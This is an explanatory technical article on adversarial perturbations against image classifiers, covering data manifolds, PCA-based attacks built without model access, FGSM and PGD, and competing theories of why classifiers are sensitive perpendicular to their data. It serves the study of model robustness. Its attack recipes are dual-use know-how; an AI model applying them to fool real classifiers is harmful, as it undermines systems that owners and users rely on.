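# Adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the data manifold, and attacks built from principal components without a model

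## What do manifold, perpendicular and principal component mean here?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a photograph, the numbers are pixel values and the label might be "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label while the true class stays the same. A person who looks at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such perturbations, according to the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

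To compute such a change, an attacker usually needs the classifier itself, the ability to query it, or a similar model. An attacker who has only the data may also be able to compute changes that fool a classifier. The argument is that real images lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, that classifiers are most sensitive to changes perpendicular to that surface, and that the data alone are enough to find the perpendicular directions. Zhang, Tian and colleagues built an attack on this reasoning in 2020, using principal components of the data. Judging it takes some geometry, because "perpendicular" is easy to define here but hard to measure.

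### Perturbations, and how attackers compute them

A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the scores are for an input whose true label is known, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes as the input changes. The result is the input gradient, a list with one entry per input number, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients in training, computes it efficiently.

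Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are standard. The L2 size is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number, and it places no limit on how many numbers change (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*). Two perturbations with the same L2 size can have very different L-infinity sizes. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 input numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.01 × √3072, about 0.55. Changing a single number by 0.55 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 55 times as large.

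The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the input, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each number in the input moves up or down by ε, depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny steps matter using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, the step changes the score by ε·m·n. This change grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the step stays at ε. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect, because its contributions to the score cancel on average. Taking signs also changes the vector's direction, which matters for later measurements of angle. If the entries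 of a gradient follow a bell curve, the sign vector is about 37 degrees away from the gradient, so an FGSM perturbation and the gradient behind it need not be equally perpendicular to a given surface.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. The attacker moves by a smaller amount α, pulls the result back into the permitted region if it has strayed outside (for L-infinity, a box reaching ε either side of the original input), recomputes the gradient at the new point and goes again:

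xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where Π stands for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from many random points in the box and found that the final losses clustered closely. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). It is also the engine of adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed inputs that the training procedure recomputes against the network as it changes.

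Both methods need the gradient of some model. An attacker without that gradient has to find a direction for the perturbation another way, and the shape of the data is the obvious source.

### The data manifold and its perpendicular directions

*Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, AI Village's explainer for hackers interested in data science, uses a handwritten 8 as its example. A scan of 28 × 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Someone can slide the 8 sideways or up, rotate it a little, scale it, or enlarge only one loop, and it remains an 8. There are perhaps 7 to 10 independent changes like these, plus their combinations. Nearly every other direction in that space leads to something nobody would write, such as the same 8 with one stray grey pixel in the corner.

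The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface in input space on or near which real data lie. A simple example is a flat sheet of paper in a room, where the sheet has two dimensions and the room has three. At any point on the sheet, two independent directions along it span the tangent space. The remaining direction, perpendicular to the sheet, spans the normal space. Codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold, which equals the dimension of the normal space. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1.

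*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues) gives the standard definition for a curved manifold. The tangent space at a point x is made up of the velocities at x of all smooth curves that stay in the manifold and pass through x. The normal space is made up of all directions at right angles to every one of those velocities, and "perpendicular" always means lying in the normal space. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions, and nobody knows the dimension of its manifold. But even if the photographs varied in 100 independent ways around each point, 2,972 independent perpendicular directions would be left. The example of a sheet of paper in a room is misleading here because the sheet has only one perpendicular direction, while an image has thousands.

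Any vector at x, including the input gradient, splits in exactly one way into a part tangent to the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the vector, so the perpendicular share of a gradient or perturbation is well defined.

A perturbed input is on-manifold if it stays on the manifold and off-manifold if it leaves it. These terms don't mean exactly the same as "tangent" and "perpendicular", because a straight step along a tangent can leave a curved manifold. From a point on a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. Tangent steps stay on the manifold only to first order, meaning that the distance from the manifold shrinks with the square of the step size.

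### Principal components as a stand-in

No one has an equation for the surface of photographs, so the tangent and normal spaces have to come from samples. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual tool. Take m data points x₁, …, xₘ with mean x̄, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

For CIFAR-10, the covariance matrix C is a 3,072 by 3,072 table in which each entry measures how two of the input numbers vary together. The variance of the data along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular to one another. C scales each eigenvector without turning it, so Cvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the data along vᵢ.

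Any direction v is a weighted sum of the components, with weights cᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The variance along v is Σ λᵢcᵢ², an average of the eigenvalues λᵢ weighted by cᵢ². So variance is largest along the component with the largest eigenvalue and smallest along the component with the smallest eigenvalue.

For points on a flat sheet of paper, the third principal component is the perpendicular direction. The data vary along the paper but not off it, so the first two eigenvalues are positive and the third is zero. If slight measurement noise moves the points off the paper, the third eigenvalue becomes small and positive. This is why low-variance components, those with small eigenvalues, are used as estimates of perpendicular directions. Calculating them requires no labels or classifier.

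In CIFAR-10 the variance is very unevenly spread. Li and colleagues report that the first 300 components preserve 96.85% of the energy of the images (roughly, their total variance) and the first 800 preserve 99.40%. The other 2,272 components share the remaining 0.6%. To describe a gradient g against this background, they compute its PCA proportion, the share of its squared length that lies in the span of the first d components:

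α_d(g) = Σᵢ≤d (g·vᵢ)² / ‖g‖²

A proportion near 1 means that g points along directions in which the images vary a lot. A direction picked at random has an expected proportion of d/3072, or just under 10% for d = 300, so a low proportion is informative about a classifier only if it is below that value.

Low-variance principal components give the perpendicular directions exactly when the manifold is flat, but they can fail when it is curved. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, the perpendicular direction at each point lies along the radius, so it changes from point to point. PCA on the whole dataset (global PCA) returns one fixed set of axes for all points. By symmetry, both eigenvalues are 1/2, so no direction has low variance, and global PCA can't identify the perpendicular direction at any point.

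Local PCA applies the same calculation to the neighbours of one point. The arc within 10 degrees either side of the circle's rightmost point is nearly straight, so most of its variance is vertical, along the arc. That variance is about 0.010, while the horizontal variance, along the radius, is about 0.00002, some 490 times less. The low-variance component is now exactly perpendicular to the circle at the middle of the arc.

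A smaller neighbourhood is not always better. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both directions adds 0.0001 to each variance. On the arc of ±10 degrees, the eigenvalues are then about 0.0102 and 0.00012, which still differ by a factor of 85. On an arc of ±1 degree, they are about 0.0002 and 0.0001, and with only a few sample points PCA could easily rank the two directions in the wrong order. Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2021), in *Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance*, prove that local PCA succeeds when the neighbourhood is small enough for curvature to be negligible, large enough for noise to be negligible, and still densely filled with data. The best size varies across a single manifold because curvature and noise vary too, as *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) stresses. Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust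 Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, write that in practice analysts typically know neither. Their method links neighbouring points into a graph and uses the graph's slowest-varying patterns, which reflect the whole dataset, to stabilise each local estimate. On a noisy wavy loop, it outperformed local PCA when both used 14 neighbours per point.

For images, the density condition is the hardest to meet. On a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the radius of a neighbourhood while keeping the same number of points in it takes roughly 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many points overall. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. The covariance matrix of 300 neighbours also has at most 299 positive eigenvalues, so at least 2,773 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would show zero variance simply because there are too few neighbours, whether or not those directions are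 perpendicular to the manifold.

That helps to explain why Li and colleagues fall back on global PCA, while warning that its leading subspace can be much larger than the real manifold. The error is at least partly predictable. If the circle lies flat on a table in three dimensions, global PCA gives eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. It again misses the radius but correctly returns the vertical, which is perpendicular to the circle everywhere. A component with exactly zero variance is always perpendicular to the manifold, since all the data lie in a flat slice at right angles to it. A component with small but positive variance may not be. The curve y = 0.01 sin(100x) has a variance of only about 0.00005 in the y direction, but it crosses the x-axis at 45 degrees, so the y direction is far from perpendicular to the curve there. Global PCA can't distinguish such a fine ripple from noise. If photographs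 contain ripples like this, and texture is a likely source, then some low-variance components run partly along the data.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters can compute the input gradient and run FGSM or PGD directly. Security researchers call this the white-box setting. According to NIST, this is a strong assumption, and the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

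An attacker who has access only to the model's answers sends altered inputs and observes the answers. If these include a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small differences between the scores. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

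An attacker who doesn't query the target model usually attacks a surrogate model, one they own, in its place. They use the surrogate's gradients to compute a perturbation and rely on transfer, which is the success of a perturbation against a model it was not made for. Some attackers look for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that fools a classifier on many inputs. Universal perturbations also transfer between network architectures, but the standard method still optimises them against a model.

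In a model-free attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from data alone, with no access to the target, no queries and no surrogate. This is stricter than most settings whose names suggest little or no access. For example, in the "no-box" setting of *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has neither the target's outputs nor its training data, just a few images that the target would probably classify correctly. But the attacker still uses a surrogate, by training a small network on those images and attacking its early layers.

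Truly model-free attacks are rare. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by the attacker's queries, the detail of the answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They describe the setting without queries as the most challenging. In their table, every attack without queries that relies on data resembling the target's either trains a network or uses an existing one. They found only one attack that succeeds with neither a pretrained model nor data overlapping the target's, which manipulates the frequencies in an image.

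"Data only" also doesn't specify which data the attacker has. It could be the target's own training set, a fresh sample from the same source, or unrelated photographs from the internet. Suya and colleagues note that an attack can become considerably weaker without a high overlap between the attacker's data and the target's. This may not carry over to principal components. Two collections of photographs with no class in common might still have similar covariance matrices, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other in almost any photograph.

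## Why would a classifier be most sensitive at right angles to its data?

An attacker can use principal components to find directions perpendicular to the data, but these help only if classifiers respond strongly to changes along them. It is easy to see why a classifier could, but harder to explain why training would produce one that does, and there are several competing accounts.

### What the data leave open

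If all the data lie on a surface, training and testing check a classifier only on that surface. Two classifiers that return the same labels there have the same accuracy, even if their labels differ elsewhere.

The smallest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. All the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, with one class at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, and the classifier returns the sign of the score

x₁ + k·x₂

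On the line the second term vanishes, so every value of k gives a perfect classifier. The decision boundary consists of the points where the score is zero, and its distance from either data point is

1/√(1 + k²)

With k = 0, the boundary runs straight between the classes and the distance from each point to the boundary is 1, the largest possible for two points 2 apart. With k = 10, the distance is about 0.1. An attacker who moves down from (1, 0), at right angles to the data, crosses the boundary at x₂ = −0.1 without getting any closer to the other class. Crossing it by moving along the data still takes a distance of 1. The input gradient of the score is (1, k), so at k = 10 the perpendicular component accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the gradient's squared length.

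Images have thousands of perpendicular directions, each with its own weight, and k is then the length of the vector of weights. A weight of only 0.2 on each of 2,500 directions gives k = 0.2 × √2500 = 10. Such a classifier can still be robust to random noise. A random perpendicular step of length r changes the score by about 0.2r, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the weight vector. The worst step of the same length changes it by 10r.

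So the data are as consistent with k = 0 as with a large k. To explain adversarial perturbations this way, one has to show that training tends to end at a large k.

### Boundary tilting

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which the effect of a tiny step grows with the number of inputs n, doesn't require a manifold. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n, so the ratio between the two stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s among MNIST's handwritten digits, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier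 was no more fragile with 51 times as many inputs.

They also constructed two classes of images. The left half is noise in both classes, and the right half is all black in one and all white in the other. A linear classifier separates these perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient to the boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs doesn't necessarily have adversarial perturbations.

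Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary extends beyond the data and can lie close to them if it is tilted. In the two-input example, k is the tangent of the angle of tilt, so k = 10 is a tilt of 84 degrees. The data don't have to be perfectly flat for a tilt to go unnoticed. If they follow a normal distribution with variance v₁ along x₁ and v₂ along x₂, the share of points that change class when the slope goes from k to k′ is

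(1/π) · [arctan(k′·√(v₂/v₁)) − arctan(k·√(v₂/v₁))]

When v₂ is a millionth of v₁, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of a boundary that gains nothing from being tilted to overfitting. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers fitted to leave a wide gap on both sides of the boundary, and varied the regularisation, which limits how closely the weights can follow individual training points. They measured the angle between each weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at a setting in between. With less regularisation than that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted from high-variance principal components to low-variance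 ones.

Contrary to the free-choice argument, the weights never tilted along directions in which the training images don't vary at all. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images in which anything common to all of them cancels, and overfitting requires some variance. In the two-input example, an SVM would return k = 0. Boundary tilting by overfitting therefore predicts sensitivity along components with small but positive variance, and none along those with zero variance.

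The result also depends on the units of the data. Tanay and Griffin tried whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales every principal component to the same variance. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

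All of this concerns linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin offered only a hypothesis about deep networks. They based it on the observation that the perturbations that fool an overfitted SVM, like those that fool deep networks, are faint and look like random noise.

### Why a steep slope might help training

Deep networks may tend toward a large k for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Suppose the labels alternate between red and blue along the line x₂ = 0. A boundary that cuts across the line has to do so between every pair of neighbours, whereas one that runs alongside it can separate the points with gentle waves, passing just below each red point and just above each blue one.

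Let h(x₁) be the height of this boundary, and let the score be k·(x₂ − h(x₁)). On the data x₂ is zero, so the score is −k·h(x₁). For the score to be 3 at the red points and −3 at the blue ones, the waves must be 3/k deep, which is 3 units when k = 1 but only 0.1 when k = 30. A steep slope (large k) therefore allows an almost flat boundary, which small training steps can reach easily, but at k = 30 that boundary is within 0.1 of every data point.

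*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) attributes a classifier's sensitivity at right angles to its data to two phases of training. In the fast clinging phase, the decision boundary moves close to the data manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bulges that put each training point on its correct side.

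The boundary clings to the data because misclassified points move it more than correctly classified ones do. If the boundary starts well above a stretch of the manifold, one class there is on the wrong side, and training on those points pulls the boundary down towards the data. The other class is already on the correct side and has little effect. If the boundary starts below, the classes swap roles and training pulls it up towards the data.

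The model also explains what the perturbations look like. A unit vector perpendicular to the data and spread over n pixels has entries of around 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Such a perturbation looks like faint noise and nothing like the class it makes the network return.

Shamir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on points along a line in a plane and on points in a plane in three dimensions, where both phases are directly visible. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from the test images to the boundary. It fell over the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further. The model predicts this pattern, but the result is weak evidence for it because the random starting boundary was already close to the images, as expected in so many dimensions, and because finding the direction to the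 boundary requires measuring angles as well as distances. The argument about shallow dimples shows that a steep slope would be convenient, but not that gradient descent finds one.

### Weights that training never changes

There is a proof for a much simpler network, and it needs neither overfitting nor convenience. It comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their classifier has d inputs and m hidden neurons, and returns the sign of

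N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The function max(z, 0), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is active on x if wᵢ·x is not negative.

The proof makes three assumptions. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of codimension ℓ. The first-layer weights wᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice, and are then trained by gradient descent. The second-layer weights uᵢ stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, which is not how people normally train networks.

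For a training input x with label y (either 1 or −1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of an active neuron is

y · L′(y·N(x)) · uᵢ · x

The gradient is zero for an inactive neuron. The factor multiplying x is a single number, so each update adds a multiple of a training input to wᵢ. The total change in wᵢ during training is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs have no perpendicular part, so their sum has none either, and the perpendicular part of wᵢ, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random initial value exactly.

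Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, each typically about 1 in size, and the two classes lie on a single line, √784 = 28 units either side of the origin. Each weight starts at a random value with a standard deviation of 1/28, so the weights in the 783 directions perpendicular to the line have a combined length of about 1. The weight along the line has to reach only 3/28, or about 0.11, to give the data a score of 3. The ratio k of the perpendicular length to the weight along the line is then about 9.3, which is large because the perpendicular weights keep their random starting values. As a result, the boundary passes within 3 units of points that lie 28 units from the origin.

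In the two-layer network, the input gradient at a data point x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, so its perpendicular part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ. The vectors ŵᵢ have no influence on which neurons are active, because x₀ lies in the subspace. They are therefore still independent random vectors, and their sum doesn't cancel out. If a neurons are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least

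√(aℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images on a flat 100-dimensional surface, with half the neurons active, the bound is 0.49 and the typical length is about 0.70.

Whether a slope of 0.70 is large depends on the sizes of the images and the scores. If each input number is about 1 in size, an image has a length of √3072, or about 55. Scores on the data stay small by comparison, because the logistic loss becomes nearly flat once a score reaches a few units and training then almost stops. A score of 3 and a slope of 0.70 suggest a boundary about 4 units away, though the slope might change along the way.

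Melamed and colleagues deal with this in a second theorem, which constructs a perturbation explicitly. To lower the score, it adds up the ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative uᵢ and subtracts those of all neurons with positive uᵢ. Each neuron responds to its own ŵᵢ in this mixture with a strength of about ℓ/d, while the other neurons' vectors contribute random interference of about √(ℓm)/d. The response outweighs the interference if the codimension is sufficiently larger than the width of the network:

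ℓ ≥ 32 · (m − 1) · log(m²d)

The resulting direction is the same for every data point in a class, and moving in the opposite direction raises the other class's score.

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and a codimension of 2,972, the condition on width allows at most 8 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the size of the perturbation is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the sign that the construction needs, the bound is about 46 times the score, so for a score of 3 it is more than twice the length of the image. The second theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size, but it does show how the vulnerability scales as the dimensions grow.

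Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) later studied wide networks in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, replacing ReLU with a smoother function whose slope never falls below some positive constant. They proved that if the network's width grows at least in proportion to the codimension, the perpendicular part of the gradient hardly changes along any perpendicular step much shorter than the square root of the codimension. Dividing the network's score by its slope then gives a fair estimate of the distance to the boundary.

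If leftover starting weights cause this sensitivity, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Under the theory, when their standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most β·√(2aℓ/m). At β = 1/(d√2), the gradient is no more than 1/√d, which corresponds to perturbations about as long as the image itself.

L2 regularisation, a penalty of ½λ times the squared length of the weights, has a similar effect. At each training step of size η, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The training data rebuild only the parts of the weights that lie along the subspace, so after T steps the perpendicular parts have shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of their starting length. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 50,000 steps, about 8% is left.

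Melamed and colleagues tested how starting weights affect three-layer networks, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the networks, and used PGD to attack 200 points. With smaller starting weights, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks restricted to the data subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since changing the supposed cause affected the predicted directions and hardly affected the others. However, neither dataset had any variance in the perpendicular directions.

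In photographs, however, even the low-variance components carry a little variance, so training does change the weights along them, but slowly. In a linear classifier that gradient descent trains on squared error, the weight along a principal component approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so a component with a 10,000th of the variance needs 10,000 times as many steps. A training run of ordinary length could leave low-variance weights close to their starting values, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. It also doesn't cover curved manifolds, which Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem. Because the leftover weights are random, two networks with different starting weights have different sensitive directions, even when they learn from the same data.

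### Offsets between clusters

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue that leftover weights are not the main cause, because their influence disappears if training goes on for long enough. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights along the data keep growing while the perpendicular ones stay the same. In the 784-input example, k falls from 9.3 to 0.93 when the score rises from 3 to 30. But at a score of 30 the loss is about 10⁻¹³, and its gradient is so small that ordinary training would take an impractical number of steps to reach that score. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in finite training.

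Their own explanation relies on the data not being exactly flat. They model an observation as

x = M·s + ζ + ω

where s is a signal with d dimensions, M places it in a space of D dimensions, ω is noise, and ζ is a random offset shared by every point in the same cluster. When training has converged, the first-layer weights are again weighted sums of training inputs. These inputs now have perpendicular parts, namely the offsets and the noise, so the weights do too, whatever their starting values were.

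Suppose two classes lie at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 and have opposite offsets of length 1, spread evenly over g perpendicular coordinates, so each coordinate of an offset has size 1/√g. The boundary with the widest margin has weights (1, 1/√g, …, 1/√g), which give the data points scores of 2 and −2. Changing every perpendicular coordinate by ε changes the score by ε·√g, so ε = 2/√g is enough to reach the boundary. This ε is 0.2 for 100 coordinates and 0.02 for 10,000, but the L2 size of the perturbation is 2 for every g. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for the clusters and two-layer networks they study, the necessary L2 size also falls as D − d grows, and the necessary L-infinity size tends to zero.

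The gap is certainly wide for real images. Three methods estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at about 9, 28 and 32, compared with 3,072 inputs. Local PCA put CIFAR-10 well below MNIST, at 9 against 38, while the other two methods put it well above, so none of these estimates is very reliable. The theorem is also better suited to signals with many more dimensions than these estimates. It assumes that cluster centres are √d from the origin and allows points to be up to √2·ln(d) from their centre. At d = 30 those distances are 5.5 and 4.8, so neighbouring clusters could overlap.

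Haldar and colleagues also conclude that needlessly high resolution makes a classifier more vulnerable, but their theorem doesn't imply that simply enlarging images makes them easier to attack. In the theorem, the distances between data points within a cluster stay the same as D grows. Enlarging a digit increases the distances between images, because the new pixels largely repeat their neighbours. The perturbation that Tanay and Griffin needed for their enlarged digits grew almost in step with those distances, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem.

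The offsets also make "perpendicular" ambiguous. An offset is perpendicular to the signal within each cluster, but it differs between clusters, so the dataset as a whole varies along it. Global PCA would find a small positive variance there. If clusters of different classes have different offsets, the offsets weakly predict the class, much like what other researchers call non-robust features. This account is then close to the behaviour of Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, whose weights used low-variance directions but never directions with no variance.

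### Explanations that don't depend on the manifold's perpendicular directions

In March 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed that networks are fragile because each class takes up far too much of the input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample it, they start from images of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then estimate the dimension of the samples from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix:

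(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This number, the participation ratio, equals the number of dimensions if the variance is the same in all of them, and 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction. For a WideResNet-28-10, an image network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under attack, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the real images of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the ratio was lower for those that withstood attacks better, down to about 250 for the most robust. Points of random noise were further from the low-dimensional sets than from the high-dimensional ones.

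This account predicts how far away the nearest misclassified input is, but not whether it lies at right angles to the data, as the two-input example shows. The data have one dimension, and the points scoring above some threshold fill part of a two-dimensional plane whether k = 0 or k = 10. The excess dimension is therefore the same in both cases, although one classifier is ten times as fragile as the other.

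The two measurements that Salvatore and colleagues compare partly overlap. Random noise has equal variance in every direction, so if the samples need to move only a little from there before the network is confident, their participation ratio will stay close to the maximum. We would therefore expect a high dimension and a short distance together, whatever causes the fragility.

If adversarial perturbations come from superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, there is no particular reason for them to be perpendicular to the data. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but raising one of them by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker could use this overlap by adding small amounts of many features that together change the reading of the one that decides the class. The direction of the perturbation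 would depend on the input patterns that activate those features. If the network learned the features from photographs, these patterns probably lie at least partly along the data.

Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't rule out every explanation based on the number of inputs. As Melamed and colleagues recount, several groups have proved that small L2 perturbations can change the output of untrained ReLU networks with random weights. These networks contain no information about the data manifold, so the direction of such a perturbation should be random relative to it. But a random direction is already close to perpendicular. If CIFAR-10 images had 100 tangent directions at each point, a random vector would have on average 97% (2,972/3,072) of its squared length in the normal space and would be about 10 degrees from that space. Finding the same percentage for an adversarial perturbation would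 therefore not be evidence for tilting, dimples or leftover weights.

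## How close to perpendicular are measured adversarial perturbations?

Comparing a measured angle with that of a random vector is easiest on artificial data, because a formula gives the exact normal space at each point.

### Circles and lines

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, placed two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They sampled 1,000 training points on each circle and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons to separate them. To raise the codimension, they added input coordinates that are zero for every data point. A circle has one tangent direction, so its codimension is the number of inputs minus 1. They computed FGSM perturbations of L2 size 1, which follow the gradient rather than its signs, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space. The results are averages over 20 training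 runs. The last column gives the share of random vectors that would fall within the same 10 degrees.

| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random vectors within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In a plane, a random vector is equally likely to make any angle between 0 and 90 degrees with the radius, so 10/90, or 11%, of random vectors fall within 10 degrees of it. With 501 inputs, a random vector has on average 1/501 of its squared length along the circle, and it typically makes an angle of about 2 degrees with the normal space.

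The perturbations are therefore much more perpendicular than chance at codimensions 1 and 10, slightly more at 100, and less perpendicular than chance at 500. At codimension 500, 7% of them are more than 10 degrees from the normal space, compared with about one random vector in 10,000. At an angle of 10 degrees, 3% of the squared length lies along the circle, 15 times the average for a random vector. One likely cause is that a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of straight pieces. If the boundary between the circles were a regular nine-sided polygon, a gradient at right angles to the nearest side could be up to 20 degrees from the radius.

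At codimension 1, the direction perpendicular to the data is also the direction of the other class, because the shortest path from the inner circle to the outer one runs along the radius. This makes the result there less impressive. The most robust boundary possible, a circle of radius 2, has gradients exactly perpendicular to the data, so a classifier with that boundary would score 100% in all four rows of the table. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a fragile classifier from a robust one. Telling them apart would require separating the radius from the added coordinates, which contain no information about the class.

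The same experiments contain better evidence about the added coordinates. The networks' accuracy under FGSM and a repeated version of it fell steadily as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell increased the codimension. The leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues describe would produce this pattern.

In the line and plane experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the two classes share one line or plane, so a perpendicular step doesn't lead towards either class. They plotted the gradient at each training point after 200 passes through the data, and almost all of the arrows point nearly straight off the line or plane, though they report no angles. This is still the clearest sign that a trained network's gradients can be closer to perpendicular than chance would explain, since random directions at codimension 1 would vary widely. The network was unusual, with 4,000 hidden neurons and a second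 layer fixed at random values.

The choice of attack can also change the angle. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained a network to separate two parallel sheets of data. FGSM perturbations against it were perpendicular to the sheets, while PGD perturbations were partly tangent. The gradient was perpendicular on the sheets but tilted sideways just off them, and PGD picks up this tilt because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

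### Gradient leaking in photographs

For photographs, Li and colleagues proposed the gradient leaking hypothesis. Let h(x) be the probability that a trained classifier assigns to one of two classes, and split its input gradient into a tangent part and a perpendicular part:

∇h(x) = v∥ + v⊥

The hypothesis is that in typical classifiers v∥ is much shorter than v⊥. If the manifold and the boundary are roughly flat and the gradient makes an angle θ with the tangent space, the distance to the boundary is about cos θ times what it would be without v⊥. In the two-input example with k = 10, cos θ is about 0.1, which matches the tenfold drop in distance. The tangent share of the gradient's squared length is cos²θ, so the distance should grow in proportion to the square root of that share.

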